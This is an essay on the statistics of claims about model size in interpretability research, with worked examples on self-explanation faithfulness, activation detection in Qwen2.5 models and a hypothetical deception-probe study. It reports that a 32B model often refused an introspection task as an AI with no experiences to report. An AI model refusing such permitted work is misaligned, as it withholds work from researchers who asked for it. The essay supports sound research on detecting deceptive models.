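In this sample, the size trend differed between groups of models. Faithfulness rose with each increase in size across six Qwen 3 models, a perfect order that would occur by chance once in 360 times. It also tended to rise with size across the Gemma 3 models, but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

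The share of highly misleading explanations, which led all five predictors to the wrong answer, shows a similar pattern. It fell from 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 7.4% for the largest, and from 12.9% to 6.2% for Gemma 3. But it was 8.4% for GPT-5 nano and 7.7% for the much more capable GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Pro (5.8% against 7.8%). Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves badly, but size stops mattering above a modest level of ability. If so, the trend in small models is real but does not extend to the most capable ones.

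*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines self-explanations in which a model edits the input to change its prediction. It reports a correlation of 0.87 between model size and how often the edit changes the prediction. The trend is in the same direction as the one Siegel and colleagues found. However, the correlation pools tasks and prompting strategies, so each model can contribute several data points.

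The 2023 claim has therefore not held up as a general statement about faithfulness. Results from Llama 2 give some support to a narrower claim, that larger models often change their answers less when they write out their reasoning. But that measure is closely tied to accuracy. For explanatory faithfulness, the better evidence suggests that larger models are more faithful, at least among small and medium-sized models.

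### A trend that broke at the next size

In an informal experiment from 2026, a trend looked convincing until one more model was tested. The experiment tested whether larger models are better at noticing changes to their own activations. A vector for a concept, such as silence or fear, was added to a model's activations, and the model was asked whether it noticed anything unusual. A judge model counted a success if the answer reported something unusual and identified the concept. In control trials without a vector, the model failed if it claimed to notice something.

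*Net detection* is the success rate with a vector minus the failure rate without one. The experiment covered six sizes of Qwen2.5 and 24,600 trials.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with a vector | 21.5% | 26.1% | 33.9% | 39.8% | 42.4% | 15.9% |
| Failure without a vector | 56.2% | 38.9% | 5.5% | 8.5% | 1.4% | 64.6% |
| Net detection (points) | −34.8 | −12.8 | +28.4 | +31.3 | +41.1 | −48.8 |
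| Refusals | 19.8% | 19.5% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 43.9% |

Among the first five models, net detection rises with each increase in size. Their scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the logarithm of size, with a p-value of about 0.01. But a straight line fitted to those scores predicts a net detection of +68 for the 32B model, which is 117 points too high.

A forecast for one new model is always less certain than the line itself. Its standard error is

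*s* · √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²),

where *s* measures how far the models scatter around the line, *n* is the number of models and *x*₀ is the logarithm of the new model's size. The 1 allows for the new model's own deviation from the trend. The last term grows as *x*₀ moves away from the average of the tested sizes, so forecasts beyond the range become less certain. Here *s* is 11.7 points and the standard error is 16.7. With five models, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, from about +15 to beyond the maximum of 100. The actual score of −48.8 is far below it.

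The author attributes this to refusals. The 32B model often replied that, as an AI, it had no experiences to report, and the judge counted this as a failure in both kinds of trial. About 65% of the control trials ended this way, so nearly all of the 64.6% failure rate comes from refusals rather than false detections. Net detection was +20.0 without the refusals, and is about +16 if a refusal in a control trial counts as noticing nothing.

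Refusals therefore explain why the score was negative, but not why it was lower than the 14B model's +41.1. Leaving refusals out also increases the share of trials with strong vectors, because the model refused 58% of the time with the weakest vectors and never with the strongest.

The author also tested a version of the 32B model that its developer had fine-tuned for programming. It never refused and scored +58.5. The author takes this as a sign that detection does improve with size but refusal training hides the improvement. This is possible, but the programming data may have improved detection in some other way, and there was no programming version of the 14B model for comparison. The original 32B model's +20.0 is just inside the forecast interval, and the programming version's +58.5 is near the middle, so how well the trend holds up depends on which score is the right one.

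Neither more trials nor a lower p-value for the first five models would have predicted this. The formula assumes that the next model follows the same line and comes from the same training pipeline. Here one trained habit, almost absent at 14B, changed the result at 32B.

### Findings that carried over to other sizes

Other claims have held across wider ranges of model size. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits for simple tasks through the training of Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B. At each size, abilities and the components behind them appeared after similar amounts of training text. Individual attention heads could change during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Models of different sizes also developed similar types of component.

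This fits Trott's finding that previous-token heads emerge at similar times but in less predictable places. A claim that models share the same types of component is also easier to support with a few models than a claim that a score changes with size. Each additional model that contains those components is another successful test, whereas a trend with size has to be separated from the differences between individual models. However, the models tested all come from one family, and the tasks are simple enough for small models to do.

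*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* comes closer than the other studies here to a proper test of extrapolation. It is from Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretability into models during training. Part of the network must represent information in terms of about 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, such as topics, and the model's predictions are computed partly from these concepts.

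The researchers trained four matched model families across three orders of magnitude of computing power. Two predict text one token at a time and two fill in masked tokens, and each pair has one family with the concept module and one without. This design can separate the effects of the module and of size. The module made the models slightly worse at predicting text, but the difference did not grow with scale.

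All the interpretability scores improved with computing power in both types of model. The larger models predicted concepts more accurately, kept labelled concepts more separate from everything else, and passed more of each prediction through the concepts. Their internal representations of the concepts also matched the labels more closely.

These scores apply to the company's own architecture, which is trained to do at least some of what they measure, such as predicting concepts. That makes its improvement less surprising, and the trend doesn't show that ordinary models become easier to interpret as they grow. An independent group also has more reason to test the method than the company has to doubt it.

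The extrapolation to the 8B model tested the loss curve much more strictly than it tested the interpretability curves. The loss forecast was a number, and it was off by 0.11 nats, a factor of about 1.12 (e^0.11) in the probability the model typically gives the correct token. Readers can judge whether that is accurate enough, and a larger error would have counted against the curve.

Guide Labs describes three of the four interpretability forecasts as "within tight bounds". If those bounds are only the natural ranges of the scores, the forecasts can't fail. To test the interpretability curves as strictly as the loss curve, a forecast would need a narrow range that the result could miss, such as 0.80 to 0.84 for a score between 0 and 1. Even then, all four scores would come from a single 8B model.

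## How should a study of a few models be designed and reported?

Psychologists have made a good case for small samples. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, point out that Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out his law of forgetting by testing only himself, that Gustav Fechner did most of his work on perception the same way, and that both men's findings have lasted more than a century. Vision scientists still often publish careful measurements of two or three people, and Smith and Little see no sign of a replication crisis in that field. They argue that each person in such a study is a repeat of the whole experiment, and that precise measurement and tight control matter more than sample size. They also admit that famous successes don't show small studies are generally reliable, because people forget the failures.

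This defence suits much of interpretability research, because researchers have more control over a model than most animal experiments allow. They can run one model thousands of times, switch off a single attention head while leaving everything else unchanged, and then switch it back on. If the behaviour disappears when the head is off and returns when it is back on, the head is one of the behaviour's causes in that model.

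One model is also enough to prove that something exists or to refute a universal claim. For example, a single working deception probe on a 1B model would refute the claim that such probes need a model of at least 7B parameters.

Psarou, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2025), in *Would you agree if N is three?*, accept this reasoning for studies of monkeys but show how little a second or third animal adds. If all *n* animals show an effect, the share of the population that has it is, with 95% confidence, at least

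(0.05^(1/*n*) − 0.05) / 0.95.

The subtraction allows for a 5% false positive rate in each animal. The resulting bound is 18% when two out of two animals show the effect, 34% for three out of three, 53% for five out of five, and only 9% for two out of three. The recommendation is therefore to use either one animal, for a conclusion about that animal, or at least five. These bounds also assume a random sample from the population, and researchers don't choose language models at random.

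The defence doesn't cover claims about model size. Fechner could vary a stimulus and measure the same person's response each time, so he could measure the whole relationship in one person. A researcher can't vary the size of one trained model. Every point on a size trend comes from a different model, so the differences between models are part of the trend. Vision scientists can rely on a few people partly because people differ little on the measures they use, but for most interpretability scores nobody knows how much models differ.

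Claims about training methods have a similar problem, because comparing one model before and after fine-tuning gives only one pair.

### What if more models are too expensive?

Requiring studies to include many models could exclude the most capable systems, which are expensive to train and are each trained only once. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* answers the same objection in psychology by pointing out that studies that are too small usually miss real effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they find.

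Suppose the true difference between two sizes is 5 points, and the standard error of the measured difference is 7.1. The result is significant only if the measured difference is at least 13.9 points, so every significant result in the right direction is at least 2.78 times the true difference.

Expense is a good reason to publish a study of one frontier model as a case study, but one model still isn't evidence about the effect of size. Psarou and colleagues also recommend reporting each subject's results separately so that others can combine studies later. This would work equally well for expensive models.

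### How should researchers spend a fixed budget?

Suppose models of the same size differ with a standard deviation of 4 points, and scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points. One model's average score on 100 prompts then has a standard deviation of √(4² + 30²/100), or 5.0 points.

| Design at each size | Standard deviation of the average score | Difference between two sizes that the study would detect 80% of the time |
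|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 100 prompts | 5.0 | 20 points |
| 1 model, 1,000 prompts | 4.1 | 16 points |
| 1 model, unlimited prompts | 4.0 | 16 points |
| 4 retrained copies, 100 prompts each | 2.5 | 10 points |

The last column is 2.8 × √2 times the standard deviation, assuming the researcher already knows how much models differ. If the researcher has to estimate this from the four copies at each size, the last figure rises from 10 to about 12 points. With only one model at each of two sizes, the researcher can't estimate it at all.

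Four copies with 100 prompts each use 400 prompts per size. Giving all 400 to one model would only reduce its standard deviation to 4.3. The best number of prompts per model depends on relative costs:

prompts per model = (σ/τ) × √(cost of another model / cost of another prompt).

Here σ/τ is 30/4, or 7.5. If adding a model takes the same resources as running 100 prompts, as it might when copies are available to download, the best number of prompts per model is 75. If it takes the same resources as 10,000 prompts, the best number is 750.

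Researchers can also reduce prompt noise without adding prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends giving every model the same questions and analysing the difference on each question, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. If two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of *r* across questions, this pairing multiplies the variance of their difference by 1 − *r*. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half). In the first row of the table, that halving would be like reducing the standard deviation from 5.0 to 4.5.

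Miller also recommends averaging several answers per question when a model's answers vary. In his example, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but more answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. He advises against reducing the variance by making the model less random, because this changes its behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

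These techniques suit a comparison of two particular models, but none of them reduces the 4 points of variation between models.

### Which models should they compare?

The best comparison changes one thing at a time within a model family. This means using the same data, tokenizer, fine-tuning and numerical precision at every size to test a claim about size, and using matched pairs, like those that would test attention design, to test a claim about a training method. Matching models on their results is less reliable than matching their training. Szablewski and colleagues caution that other behavioural differences between training methods may remain even after the strength of a behaviour is equalised.

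If nobody has retrained the models being studied, a researcher can estimate the between-model variation from smaller ones, for example by measuring the same score in the ten 410M PolyPythias. An estimate from ten models is still rough. If the estimated standard deviation is 4 points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.8 to 7.3 points.

The larger risk is that the variation changes with size. Van der Wal and colleagues found outliers only at 410M, the largest size they trained. Variation between seeds also doesn't capture differences between training recipes. It therefore helps to report how much variation would undermine the result, so that readers can judge whether that much is plausible. For example, a 15-point difference between two models stops being significant once each score has a standard deviation above 5.4 points, since 1.96 × √2 × 5.4 is about 15.

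For a claim about size, a whole training run counts as one model, however many checkpoints it has. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, but they all share starting weights and data order, so an unlucky run can affect many of them. In the PolyPythias, a run's answers increasingly agree with its own final answers late in training, while agreement between different seeds stays moderate. Checkpoints are still useful for finding out when something develops during training.

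### How does the choice of training runs affect a forecast?

Developers often train larger models on more data, which makes it hard to tell which of the two caused a change. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analysed this problem for pretraining loss. A standard formula is

loss = *A* · *N*^(−α) + *B* · *D*^(−β) + *E*,

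where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Many studies use a fixed ratio *k* of tokens to parameters, so *D* = *kN*. If α and β are equal, the formula becomes

loss = (*A* + *B* · *k*^(−α)) · *N*^(−α) + *E*.

A researcher can then estimate only the sum in brackets, not how much of it comes from size and how much from data. In practice, the exponents differ slightly (0.34 and 0.28 in one well-known study), so a researcher can separate the two effects in principle, but with great uncertainty. This has little effect on a forecast for a larger model with the same ratio, but a forecast for a different ratio can be badly wrong.

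Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters. Sets of runs that varied size and data more independently gave better predictions for held-out models in 97.3% of comparisons. They also checked whether 24 published designs covered a wide enough range of data-to-size ratios to separate the effects of size and data well. Thirteen did not, though most of these failures were moderate and did not make the fitted curves unusable.

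These results are about loss in very small models, but the same confounding can affect interpretability scores. Pythia instead uses about 300 billion training tokens for every model, which is roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for the 70M model and 25 for the 12B model. A size trend in Pythia therefore describes the effect of increasing model size with the amount of data held fixed, which may differ from the trend in a family where larger models were trained on more data.

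### Which analysis suits so few models?

After averaging each model's scores, a researcher can test the trend with an *exact permutation test*, which goes through every possible assignment of scores to sizes. The test assumes only that every assignment would be equally likely if size had no effect, so the scores don't need to follow a bell curve.

With three models, the p-value still can't fall below 1/6, even if the test uses the distances between scores. With several families, the researcher should shuffle scores only within each family, so that differences between families don't count as effects of size. For a family of three models and a family of four, there are 3! × 4! = 144 ways to assign the scores to the models. If the scores rise with each increase in size in both families, or fall with each increase in both, the p-value is 2/144, or 0.014.

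Retrained copies help even more. With four copies at each of three sizes, the size labels can be assigned in 34,650 ways, so a clear trend can easily reach significance. But the conclusion still applies only to that model family, and the test can be misleading if results vary more among larger models than among smaller ones.

### Leaving out one model at a time

A second check is to refit the trend without each model in turn, because a single model can greatly change the trend or reverse it. In the informal experiment on whether six Qwen2.5 models detect changes to their activations, net detection rises by 9 points for each tenfold increase in size when all six models are included. Without the 32B model, it rises by 55 points, and without the 0.5B model, it falls by 19 points.

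Refitting the slope with each model left out in turn can't show what an untested model will do. Before the 32B model was included, scores had risen from each model to the next, so the slope would have stayed positive whichever model the researcher left out. With only three models, each refit is a line through two points.

The refits can also provide a standard error. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, gives the *jackknife* formula

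√( (*G* − 1)/*G* × Σ(*b*₍g₎ − *b*)² ),

where *G* is the number of clusters, *b* is the slope from all the data and *b*₍g₎ is the slope without cluster *g*. A *cluster* is a group of observations that may resemble each other, here all the scores from one model. For the six Qwen models, the standard error is 51 points, so the slope of 9 says almost nothing about the direction of the trend.

### Cluster-based intervals

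Other cluster-based standard errors estimate the noise from how far each cluster's scores fall from the fitted line. They let a researcher keep every prompt in the analysis while allowing for the similarity of scores from the same model. They usually need many clusters, and they can fail badly when one cluster strongly influences the line.

*Leverage* measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly a model's score pulls the fitted line toward itself. For models of 7B, 13B and 70B parameters, the 70B model has a leverage of 0.95, so the line passes almost exactly through its score, whatever that score is. If an unusual training run shifts the score, only 5% of that shift appears as distance from the line. The method then underestimates the noise and gives an interval that is too narrow.

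The guide recommends nearly always checking such intervals with a *bootstrap*. One version randomly flips the sign of each cluster's errors. Three clusters have only eight possible patterns of signs, which form four mirror-image pairs, so even this method can't produce strong evidence from three models.

If only one model family uses a training method, that family is the cluster, and leaving it out makes the method's effect impossible to calculate. According to the guide, researchers should probably not believe the original estimate in such a case. The comparison of attention designs in Pythia and Qwen2.5 has this problem.

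A *placebo regression* is an easy way to detect an analysis that uses the wrong unit. The researcher replaces each model's size with a random number, reruns the whole analysis, and repeats this many times. A sound analysis should produce a significant effect about 5% of the time. If the rate is much higher, the analysis probably counts prompts or datasets as if they were separate models.

### Mixed-effects models

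Two ecology papers seem reassuring about mixed models with very few groups. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, simulated plants growing at different temperatures on two to eight mountains, with 5,000 datasets for each case. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, simulated trees at three, five or ten sites. Both found that, with fewer than five groups, a mixed model could estimate effects such as that of temperature or sunlight reasonably well but estimated the variation between groups poorly.

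The reassurance doesn't apply to model size. Temperature varies within each mountain, so every mountain provides its own estimate of the effect, but each model has only one size. Studying size is like asking whether taller mountains have shorter plants, where each mountain is a single data point. The uncertainty about the effect of size depends directly on the variation between groups, which both papers found hard to estimate.

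*A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* also warns that with fewer than five groups, the estimate of this variation may collapse to zero (a *singular fit*). In one of Oberpriller and colleagues' simulations, singular fits had a false positive rate of about 10% instead of 5%. They recommend switching to a fixed effect for each group when this happens. That would not work here, because a separate effect for every model would absorb all the differences between sizes, and the effect of size could not be estimated.

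Mixed models are still useful for effects that vary within a language model, such as the difference between two kinds of prompt. They become useful for studying size when the data include many language models from several families, as in the leaderboard study by Hardy and colleagues. Oberpriller and colleagues suggest at least eight groups, and more would be better for studying size.

With three or four models, it is best to plot the scores and describe them without claiming a general trend. With five to about ten models from one family, the researcher can use one average per model, a permutation test and the leave-one-out check. With several families, a simple option is to calculate one slope per family and treat the slopes as the data. For three families, the 95% interval then extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average slope, so the results are weak evidence about other families.

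### What should the paper report?

A reader should be able to work out how many models the claim depends on. The following items make this possible.

- **Models per pipeline.** List the separately pretrained models in each family, and identify any that are fine-tuned or compressed copies of another. Say how many tokens each model saw and whether its size counts total or active parameters.
- **Every point.** Plot each model with a label, including failed and excluded runs. A fitted line should be visibly different where it extends beyond the tested sizes.
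- **What each error bar covers.** A conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks for the source of variation, the method of calculation, and whether the bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. A suitable caption would be "95% intervals over prompts, for one trained model per size; they exclude variation between training runs."
- **Results per dataset.** Show each model's score on each dataset next to the average. Miller also recommends giving the number of questions and the number of independent groups they belong to. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, ignoring the groups made the standard error three times too small.
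- **All metrics tried.** Include the scores, layers, cut-offs and definitions of size that showed no trend or the opposite one. Yeo and colleagues published all four of their scores for Llama-2, which is why readers can see that they conflict.
- **The smallest detectable effect.** Calculate it before the study, using models as the unit. Bayat Makou and colleagues at least say that their five models are too few to separate size from other explanations.

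The last item is easy to get wrong because most power calculations concern the number of prompts. For example, *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) used a pilot with 100 questions to project that detecting an 8.8-point gap in one model 80% of the time would take about 400 questions, and that detecting a 1.6-point gap in another would take over 5,000. Both figures are for questions per model, not the number of models.

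The projections also start from the gaps in the pilot, which are uncertain. The 8.8-point gap had an interval from −1.5 to 19.1. It would be better to start from the margin used in equivalence testing, which is the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

### How strong should the wording be?

The wording of a claim should match the models and comparisons behind it.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
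|---|---|
| "This model does X" | One model and enough prompts |
| "This component causes X in this model" | An intervention on the component, with controls |
| "In these three models, the larger ones scored higher" | The same prompts for all three, with intervals over prompts |
| "The score tends to rise with size in this family" | At least five sizes, or several copies at fewer sizes, with a test that treats each model as one observation |
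| "The score rose with size in the families we tested" | Such evidence in each family, with every family's slope shown |
| "The score increases with size" | Consistent trends in at least five varied families, on several datasets, with checks for general ability and chance level |
| "Greater size causes a higher score" | Matched training runs that change only size, with several seeds and a stated rule for the amount of data |

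Five is a minimum for two reasons. If a test uses only the order of the models and nobody predicted the direction of the trend, a significant result requires at least five models, even when their order is perfect. By Psarou and colleagues' formula, a claim about more than half of all model families also requires at least five families, even when all of them show the trend. Each family must show the trend convincingly on its own, and the result still would not support conclusions about sizes beyond those tested. A correct prediction for a larger model, published before anyone tests that model, would add much stronger evidence about larger sizes.

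Broader claims about a training method likewise need more evidence. One pair of models is enough to report that the tuned model scored higher, but concluding that the tuning raises the score requires several matched pairs from different base models.

### Rewriting an abstract

A hypothetical study tests deception probes on three chat models from one family, with 7B, 13B and 70B parameters. Each model answers 2,000 prompts from each of four datasets. Average probe accuracy is 71%, 74% and 83%, respectively. The researchers also test one version of the 7B model tuned for reasoning, which scores 79%. Their abstract has five sentences.

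The sentence "We show that deception becomes easier to detect as language models scale" is about language models in general, but the study covers only one model family. A better version is "We trained deception probes on three chat models from one family, with 7B, 13B and 70B parameters."

A study of three models might report, "Across 24,000 measurements, accuracy increases significantly with model size (p < 0.001)." This p-value is calculated as if each prompt were a separate test of the effect of size. The sentence should instead give the scores and the real sample size: "Average accuracy was 71%, 74% and 83% for the three models, from smallest to largest. Accuracy rose with each increase in size on two of the four datasets, and the 13B model scored highest on the other two. Three models are too few for a significance test of the effect of size."

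"Reasoning training makes deception even more detectable" is too general a conclusion to draw from one pair of models. The paper should instead say, "A reasoning-tuned version of the 7B model scored 8 points higher than the original on the same prompts. We did not test whether this holds for other models."

Suppose the false alarm rates in a study were 5%, 4% and 6%. The paper should report that the rates were between 4% and 6% and did not consistently rise or fall with model size, but that a trend could still exist in other models. It should not conclude that model size has no effect on false alarms.

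The study doesn't test the claim in the sentence *"Our results suggest that monitoring will become easier at the frontier."* The researchers could cut the sentence or replace it with a forecast that someone can check: "A straight line through our three scores predicts 92% for a 400B model from this family. If models vary around the line with a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval runs from 75% to the maximum of 100%."
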